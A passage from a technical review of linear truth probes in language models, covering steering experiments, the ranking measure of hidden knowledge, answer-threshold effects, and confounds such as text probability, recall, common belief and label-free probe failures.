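| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
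| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone could switch the answers. The average divergence on unrelated instructions was below 0.05 in the four models for which Yu and colleagues report it, so these directions weren't simply disrupting the models' output in general. In the two smallest models, the switching rate fell sharply as the cones gained dimensions.

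A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five separate representations of truth. Suppose the answer depends on a single direction. Five vectors at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that direction, so adding any of them would push the answer the same way. Removal is a harder test, because removing one of them from a hidden state that lies along that direction would shorten the state's component in that direction by only a fifth. The high switching rates after removal are therefore better evidence of several dimensions, though a reduction of a fifth could be enough to switch the answer when the model only slightly prefers "Yes".

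Yu and colleagues also report that only the first axis had any similarity to the mean difference, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B, while the cosines of the other axes were around 0.000000001. Even random directions in a space of that size typically have cosines of about 0.01, so the search procedure probably forced these axes to be perpendicular to the mean difference. In that case, the near-zero values don't show how the model represents truth.

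Another limitation is that "Yes" was the correct answer to every true statement and "No" to every false one, so a direction for agreement would meet all the goals as well as a direction for truth. When the researchers let the models answer with any word, some answered "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. This suggests that the directions aren't tied to one English word, but it doesn't distinguish truth from agreement.

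### What a successful push proves

If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its answers, this shows that the later layers respond to a shift along that direction, at that token and layer and with that prompt. The test needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction can change answers. Cho and colleagues computed a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and pushed Qwen2-7B both ways along it on the other 617. Results at the two extremes differed by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction. In all six models they tested, the learned direction beat the controls by at least 4 points.

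It is unclear what the direction represents. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text had a false-to-true effect of 0.70, almost as large as that of the cities direction. Yet Marks and Tegmark computed this difference without truth labels, and its probe classified some true-false sets worse than chance. Truth and text probability are correlated in the Spanish test statements, so a push towards either could change the verdict. Testing the same push on negated Spanish statements, where the two conflict, would be more informative.

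Pushing a hidden state along the direction can also change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning from Makelov and colleagues that hidden states outside their natural range can activate dormant pathways. Copying a position along the direction from a real example, as in the birth-year experiment, reduces this risk. Removing the direction instead tests whether correct answers depend on it. If the answers stay correct, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

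Most of these experiments measure a one-word verdict or the probabilities of prepared answers. A direction that switches "TRUE" to "FALSE" doesn't necessarily make a model write more accurate text. The general direction in the earlier comparison of truth domains even made correct answers to factual questions slightly less likely.

A failed push is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read the truth perfectly while the model was answering a rival, but pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect. Those pushes reached only 8.6 percent of the hidden state's typical length, while Cho and colleagues used up to 25 percent. The model had also answered none of the rival's questions truthfully before the push, so a shift towards the truth that was too small to change any answer could have gone unnoticed. Recording the answer margin as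 well as the answer would reveal such a shift.

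## Comparing what the probe reads with what the model says

Early papers often found that a probe was more accurate than the model's answers, and some researchers concluded that models contain information that their answers don't reflect. But the comparison often favours the probe, because it classifies a given answer instead of generating one and was trained on labelled examples. Researchers therefore need a measure that treats the probe and the model alike.

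### Measured knowledge and hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. For one question, they take every pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. The model's knowledge under a given score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

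Three correct wordings and four incorrect answers make 12 pairs. If the score ranks nine of them correctly, *K* is 0.75, while random scores would give about 0.5. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

*K* resembles AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question, so anything that shifts all their scores equally cancels out. This also makes *K* better evidence of knowledge. A classifier that judges answers one at a time can succeed by detecting that the model is unsure, and recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one.

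By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score from its internal states gives a higher average *K* than every score from its output probabilities, by more than chance variation. Nobody can test every possible output score, so researchers can show hidden knowledge only relative to the ones they tested.

### The scores to compare

| Score | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Generated answer | Let the model answer the question and check the result |
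| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or take their geometric mean so that long answers aren't penalised |
| The model's own verdict | Show the model the question with an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "True" |
| Logit margin | Ask for a yes-or-no verdict and subtract the model's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes" |
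| Probe | Apply a linear classifier to the hidden state after the question and answer |

The verdict and the margin are nearly the same score. If the model puts almost all its probability on the two answer words, the probability of the positive one is 1/(1 + *e*^−*m*), where *m* is the margin. This probability rises with *m*, so both scores rank the answers in the same order.

The margin is also similar to a linear probe. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with a stored vector for that word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the margin is therefore the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between the vectors for "yes" and "no". Comparing a probe with the margin means comparing a direction fitted to labels, often in a middle layer, with the direction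 the model uses to choose its answer.

Gekhman and colleagues, for example, asked Gemma-2-9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct | Answer probability | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
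| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly but gives every answer a probability below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 it would reject every answer, so a perfect *K* doesn't guarantee correct verdicts.

The verdict fails to rank one pair because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie at 0.980. Rounding may have caused the tie, since all the verdicts above 0.9 match multiples of 1/256, the spacing just below 1 in a number format that language models commonly use. A margin computed more precisely might separate the two answers.

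A rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right, so the example doesn't show that the hidden states are necessary either.

### Early disagreements between probes and answers

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes disagree with models' answers. They tested the early models GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in all six combinations of model and data set, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points.

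They sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- **Confabulation:** the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong.

Liu and colleagues took the last term from earlier work and didn't mean by it that the models intended to deceive. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. A weighted average of the probe's and the answers' probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations, so each source had some information the other lacked.

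Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases. The models' verdicts on it were 50 to 51 percent accurate, which is what a model would get on a balanced set by always giving the same verdict. Many of these cases may therefore reflect a fixed preference for one word.

The labelled examples also account for some of the gap. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

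In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied a model's errors by having a probe choose among 30 answers that the model had generated to the same question. In some cases the model consistently gave a wrong answer, but the probe picked a correct one. This suggests that the hidden states contain information that the model's usual answer doesn't reflect. However, the probe could pick a correct answer only if the model had generated one.

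### Three models and a thousand answers per question

Gekhman and colleagues designed their study to test for hidden knowledge directly. They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. The procedure had five steps:

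1. For each of about 1,700 test questions, generate the model's most likely answer and sample 1,000 more.
2. Add the correct answer from the data set if it isn't among them. This was necessary for 64 percent of the questions.
3. Have a language model compare each answer with the correct one and label it.
4. Score every answer by its probability, its length-adjusted probability, the model's own verdict, and a probe.
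5. Compute *K* for each question and score, and compare the averages.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The correct example was the model's most likely answer, and the incorrect example was another answer sampled from the model. These pairs were meant to train the probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions the model could answer.

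The probe had a higher average *K* than all three output scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was statistically significant. Its *K* was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output score, with a gap of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. An increase from 0.60 to 0.84, for example, would be a gap of 40 percent. The model's own verdict was the best output score in every combination, which means the models could recognise answers they were unlikely to generate.

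For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. That share fell to 7.2 percent when the test also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

A probe that only detected likely answers couldn't produce this result, because it would rank an answer the model never generates near the bottom. But the correct answer came from a data set, while the incorrect ones came from the model. If names in the data set have a distinctive form, the probe could rank the correct answer higher for that reason. Researchers could check this by including the correct answers to other questions as decoys, since these come from the same data set but are wrong for this question.

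Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one of the sampled answers:

| Method | Correct answers, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Most likely answer, token by token | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added | 32.0% |
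| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

The probe improved on the usual answer by 2.5 percentage points, or 12 percent in relative terms, and on answer probability by 1.4 points. The practical gain from hidden knowledge was small, mainly because the models so often failed to generate a correct answer for the probe to choose. The comparison omits the model's own verdict, which was the strongest output score in the main test.

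### A misplaced threshold

Some apparent gaps between a probe's accuracy and the model's can arise without hidden knowledge, because a model can rank statements well and still give them all the same answer. Suppose the logit margin of "yes" over "no" averages 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0. Only about one false statement in 740 falls below 0, so the model answers "yes" to nearly everything and gets about 50 percent right if half the statements are true.

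Yet the margin ranks Φ(2/√2) = 92 percent of the true-false pairs correctly. Moving the threshold to 4, halfway between the averages, raises accuracy to Φ(1) = 84 percent. Suppose a probe separates the averages by 2.5 standard deviations instead of 2. It ranks 96 percent of the pairs correctly and reaches 89 percent accuracy at its best threshold. Someone who compared only the probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers would report a gap of 39 points, of which 34 come from the threshold behind the answers.

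Villuri and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B. They asked the model whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time. Its margins still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

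The researchers fitted a new threshold for the margin on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. This raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 50.0 to 81.0 percent. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. A probe on the hidden states was 89.8 percent accurate. The threshold therefore accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the original answers and that of the probe, but the probe still made about half as many errors as the answers with the corrected threshold.

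Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as changing the threshold. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while the AUROC of the margins hardly changed. The base model, before any instruction training, also answered "yes" almost every time, so later training for agreeable answers didn't create the problem.

In larger models, little was left for the probe to add:

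| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because in 113 of 1,200 cases it wrote neither "yes" nor "no". Restricting it to those two words fixed the problem, and fitting a threshold as well brought no further improvement.

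The threshold also depends on the prompt. The researchers tested five models with different wordings, answer words and orders of the options, 90 combinations in total. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUROC of the margins varied much less. The same model may therefore look ignorant or competent depending on the prompt.

Moving the threshold doesn't fix every failure. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margins had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each.

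Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but their second task is an exception. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the 0.6B model whether a given final position was correct. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. On longer paths both were close to chance, at 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe.

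The logic task also measures more than logic, since a probe on the 0.6B model still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. Many of the invalid conclusions are evidently implausible even without the premises.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40 percent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores. The comparable gap in the logic study is the relative difference in AUROC between probe and margin, which is 9 percent for the 0.6B model and 1 percent for the 8B model. The gaps for the factual questions range from 14 to 57 percent.

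The tasks probably account for much of this difference. The logic prompts contain everything needed for the answer, while the factual questions require the model to recall obscure names. Gekhman and colleagues also took their incorrect answers from the model's own samples, which makes them hard to tell from correct ones using a score based on the model's probabilities. Only the probe learned from labels, so a fairer comparison would use a classifier that combined the three output scores and trained on the same labels. That classifier would still count as an output score under their definition.

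### Errors the probe detects but cannot predict

A probe can also detect a problem without predicting what the model will do about it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave multi-step arithmetic problems to four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. They tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

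Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. They also detected types of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91. Signals from the output, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words, had AUROCs below 0.70. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers. When asked for a confidence score, they gave only extreme values, and their high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as their low-confidence ones.

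But among problems the model otherwise got right, the probes did no better than chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer when corrupted (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

The hidden states may still contain the information. The researchers trained the probes to detect corrupted steps, and a probe trained on the failures themselves might have found another direction. There were also few such failures to predict, because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even when no step was corrupted.

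The comparison with the output is also incomplete, because none of the output signals came from asking the model whether the earlier step was correct and recording the margin. The results on misplaced thresholds make this the obvious test to run before concluding that a model detects an error but can't report it.

Goel and colleagues also tried to correct answers by having the model redo the earlier step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The alarm rate fell from at least 96 percent to between 32 and 39 percent, but redoing the step made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score was safer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and made none wrong, though these numbers are too small to establish how safe the method is.

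### Facts that appear once in the training data

In most studies, researchers can only guess whether a fact was in a model's training data. *LUMOS* avoids this problem by using OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. It uses multiple-choice questions about common entities and about rare ones whose names appear exactly once in the corpus. It compares the models' answers with a linear probe and with SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network. The table gives their scores in percent.

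| Model | Entities | Answer accuracy | Linear probe | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | common | 87 | 82 | 91 |
| 7B | rare | 54 | 84 | 76 |
| 32B | common | 92 | 72 | 93 |
| 32B | rare | 68 | 84 | 79 |

The researchers conclude that the 7B model encodes rare facts but often fails to retrieve them, and that this gap narrows in larger models. They also warn that the absolute values of different measures aren't comparable. For example, on common entities, the linear probe for the 32B model scored 20 points below the model's answers, even though a model can't answer questions better than it knows the facts.

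Comparing common and rare entities is safer because it uses one measure at a time, but the two classifiers gave different results. The linear probe did as well on rare entities as on common ones, while SAPLMA did 14 to 15 points worse on the rare ones. The evidence that models encode rare facts as clearly as common ones therefore depends on the classifier.

The researchers also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. The 7B model's verdicts were right for 28 percent of its answers to academic questions from the corpus and 66 percent of its answers about events after its training. The paper attributes the second result to overconfidence, but underconfidence fits the figures better. The model had answered 76 percent of the academic questions and 33 percent of the questions about later events correctly. If it had called every answer incorrect, its verdicts would have been right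 24 and 67 percent of the time, which is close to what the researchers measured. The margins might show whether the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The 32B model correctly judged 84 percent of its answers to the academic questions but only about 54 percent of its answers about later events. The set on later events included only questions that all three model sizes had failed in every open-ended attempt. A correct choice on such a question is often a lucky guess, and the model has little basis for checking it.

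### Steering towards "unknown"

If a model has information that its answer doesn't reflect, changing its hidden states might bring that information out. Sadeghi and Becker tested a related idea on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and allowed the models to reply "I don't know". They generated each model's most likely answer and five sampled ones, and sorted the wrong answers into groups:

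- **Reachable errors:** at least one of the five samples was correct.
- **Uncertain errors:** no answer was correct, and the wrong answer recurred in at most two samples.
- **Confident errors:** no answer was correct, and the wrong answer recurred in at least four samples.

They then computed the difference in mean hidden states between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was. They pushed the hidden states along this direction towards "unknown", and compared the effect with that of a random direction that had the same side effect on neutral text. The first four rows of the table give the change in the share of "I don't know" replies, in percentage points.

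| Result | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Reachable errors that became correct | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Reachable errors that became correct, random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The push turned many uncertain errors into abstentions and lost few correct answers. It left nearly all the confident errors in place, which users are least likely to notice. It rarely turned an error into a correct answer, and a random push did so about as often. Sadeghi and Becker think these few corrections occurred because the right and wrong answers were nearly tied, rather than because the model retrieved the fact.

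The low number of corrections is weak evidence against hidden knowledge. There were only 33 to 71 reachable errors per model, so 3 percent is a single question. The push was also towards abstaining, so a direction computed from correct and incorrect answers would be a better test of retrieval. Five samples also miss many reachable answers. If the model gives the correct answer 5 percent of the time, the probability that all five samples miss it is 0.95⁵ = 0.77.

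The model abstained on 68 to 92 percent of the questions with no correct answer, so the direction may mostly represent whether the model is about to abstain, rather than whether it has the fact.

A simple output score again did about as well as the probe at separating uncertain from confident errors. The score measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first words of the answer. However, the probe was better at finding questions with a reachable answer once the researchers included abstentions.

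### How to support a claim of hidden knowledge

Such a claim needs a comparison in which the output scores have a fair chance:

1. Choose questions with one clear answer, and collect many incorrect answers that the model finds plausible. Add the correct answer if the model never generates it, along with decoys from the same source.
2. Divide the data by question into training, validation and test sets.
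3. Compute the answer probability, the model's own verdict and the margin. Try several prompts, including some with worked examples, and choose among them on the validation set. Also fit a combination of these scores to the training labels.
4. Train the probe on the same labels, and choose its layer and penalty on the validation set.
5. Train a baseline on visible features of each answer, such as its length, its format and the words it shares with the question.
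6. Compute *K* on the test questions. Take the difference between the probe and the best of the other scores, with a bootstrap interval over questions.

Step 5 can overturn a result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each input through the same layers several times. A probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions and picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether there was a final-answer line, was right 35 times. On a second set of 32 questions, with unfinished answers removed, the probe was right 27 times and the selector 24, too small a difference to be conclusive.

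Villuri and colleagues got a similar result when they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, ten visible features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 under strict labels, while the probe reached 0.82. The models' wrong conclusions were often fragments, which a reader could recognise without the hidden states.

If the model's verdicts are no better than chance, comparing the margin with the probe helps to locate the problem:

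| AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About as high | The threshold is misplaced | Fit a new threshold, or add worked examples |
| Near 0.5 | High | The information doesn't reach the answer words | Use the hidden states |
| Near 0 | High | The model has reversed the answer labels | Use plain words such as "yes" and "no" |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe finds nothing to recover | Give the model room to reason, or use a more capable one |

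## Whether the direction stands for truth or for something correlated with it

A direction can classify unseen statements, change a model's answers and rank answers better than the model's own output, and still stand for some property other than truth. In simple factual data, true statements also tend to be probable text, match what the model can recall, and agree with what most people believe. To tell such a property apart from truth, researchers need true statements that lack it or false statements that have it.

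### Probable text

Adding "not" to statements makes text probability disagree with truth, changing their correlation in LLaMA-2-70B from positive to negative. If half the statements are true, and log probabilities follow bell curves of equal width for true and false statements, then a correlation of *r* puts the two averages 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations apart. The table uses this formula to estimate the AUROC of a score that measured only log probability.

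| Statements | Correlation with truth | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

A probe that does well on all four sets must therefore use more than text probability.

To train probes for text probability, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One passage, a market report on sweaters, ends with "This study covers the latent demand outlook for", where "for" is the most likely token. Such text is neither true nor false, and the probes trained on it did worse than chance on some of the true-false datasets.

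A probe trained only on affirmative statements could still succeed by detecting a property narrower than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", as between Beijing and China, which would behave like the polarity-sensitive direction. Training on both affirmative and negated statements stops the probe from relying on association. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words also counts against this explanation, since neither sixty-one nor seventy-four is especially associated with being the larger number.

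### Successful recall

A probe might instead detect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect this recall. A model trained on many texts that mention "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it comes from a strong learned association, much as a correct answer would.

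The researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 incomplete sentences built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They sorted the answers in three steps:

1. Compare the model's answer with the database. Correct answers form the first group.
2. For each wrong answer, block the attention mechanism from carrying information from the subject ("Barack Obama") to later tokens, and measure how much the probabilities of the next word change.
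3. Call the error "associated" if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, and compared the probes with two simple scores. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
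|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, a subject's popularity detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, even though measuring it requires no access to the model. Much of the probes' success on these errors may therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors are harder to detect, and they are more common for popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. For the most popular subjects, 14 percent of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated. For the least popular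 subjects, about one in a hundred errors was associated.

Training the model to refuse questions had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. It refused 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused of those it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

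Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from the sorting rule, which selects errors that depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention measurements. They also found similar effects for correct answers and associated errors when they directly disturbed the hidden states of the subject and the last token. But an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so these states reflect more than recall. The last-token probe used only the final layer, and an earlier one might have done better.

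Recall alone also can't explain how probes classify prepared statements. The cities set contains one true and one false statement about each city, and a model that can recall which country Chicago is in can do so equally well in both cases. A probe can separate the two only if the hidden state reflects whether the stated country matches the recalled one. Cheang and colleagues mainly analyse the last token of an unfinished sentence, when there is not yet a stated answer to compare.

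These results count most strongly against using a probe as a fact-checker. If a model has stored the wrong birthplace for someone, a direction that represents what the model treats as true should give that birthplace a high score.

### Common belief

The statement "Lima is in Peru" is both true and widely believed. If every true statement in the data is widely believed and every false one is not, the labels "true" and "widely believed" are identical. The mean difference, the fitted probe and every test score are then the same with either label, and collecting more statements of the same kind doesn't help determine which one the direction stands for.

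Interventions don't resolve the ambiguity either. If shifting a model's activations along the direction makes it answer "TRUE" to the statement that Lima is in Poland, the shift could have changed the model's representation of whether the statement is true or of whether people generally accept it.

Telling truth apart from common belief requires test statements on which they differ, such as popular misconceptions and little-known truths, but researchers can label these correctly only if they know where common belief is wrong. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that a probe learns to predict the labels, which may be wrong. Suppose common belief is mistaken on 50 of 1,000 statements, and the people who write the labels share the mistake on 30 of them. A perfect detector of truth would agree with 970 of the labels and a perfect detector of common belief with 980, so researchers who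 chose the detector that better matched the labels would choose the wrong one.

A useful test would be to train a probe only on uncontroversial facts, then apply it to misconceptions that the model can correct when asked. If the probe still scored the misconceptions as false, it probably wouldn't be just a detector of common belief. If the model couldn't correct the misconceptions, a failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned them as facts.

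### Any property that stands out

Contrast-consistent search uses no labels, so wrong labels can't mislead it. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the method's consistency and confidence terms. Burns and colleagues had hoped that few properties other than truth would satisfy them.

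A classifier can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking an irrelevant property, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the classifier gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0. Otherwise, it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the loss are zero.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe and any set of verdicts one would like it to give. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the desired one, replace *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The consistency loss stays the same, because

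(1 − *p*⁺) + (1 − *p*⁻) − 1 = −(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)

and squaring removes the sign. The confidence loss also stays the same in the symmetrical version that the researchers use. The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can produce such classifiers or that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

The researchers first asked Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of three label-free methods on sentiment fell to 50 percent. Principal components and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. Many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, did the same.

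The difference between the two hidden states can carry information about the extra word only if the word changes how the model represents "positive" and "negative". Otherwise, subtraction should cancel the word, since both versions of the prompt contain it. The methods must therefore have found a combination of the added word and the answer.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The label-free methods then predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction may instead detect whether the answer repeats the word in Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies in the worked examples because she disliked capitalism, but she stated no opinion on the test question. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the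 wrong answer she would give about companies, while doing well on other topics. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the correct answer, but the label-free methods found a more prominent feature. Adding more consistency rules may not help, because a character's beliefs can be consistent too. A flat-earther who thinks "The Earth is flat" is true will also think "The Earth is not flat" is false.

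Levinstein and Herrmann's results with LLaMA-30B show that a probe can have a low loss but classify statements poorly. Their linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004, while the best constant guess, a probability of 0.4 for every statement, gives a loss of 0.2. The probes still classified only 53 to 56 percent of the statements correctly.

### Many directions and one mean difference

Even with accurate labels, many different directions can score well. Suppose the averages for true and false statements are 10 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in every direction. One can choose 20 mutually perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the difference between the averages. Along each direction, the averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. All 20 probes would appear to detect truth, although the averages differ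 by a single vector.

We can't tell how many representations of truth a model has by counting successful probes, just as we can't by counting the axes of a concept cone. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy.

Removing directions gives more information than counting them. Marks and Tegmark draw on a theorem by Belrose and colleagues about removing the difference between the average true and false hidden states. Every linear score then has the same average for both classes, which implies that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected log loss than a constant guess. The guarantee applies only to data with the same averages, and other topics may have different ones. It also applies to whatever the labels track, so if all true statements in the data are widely believed, the removal erases common belief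 along with truth.

### How a truth direction could arise in training

It is not obvious why a network trained only to predict text would sort statements by truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it does so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page has claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model can predict the rest better by giving false statements a higher probability.

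They tested the idea with artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One might stand for "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first pair to work out which case it is in can predict the last token better. With a very large number of attributes, the average saving is

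*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

The simplest model has one attention layer followed by a normalisation step, which divides each vector by its length. Every subject and attribute has its own vectors, all at right angles to each other. The truth signal develops as follows:

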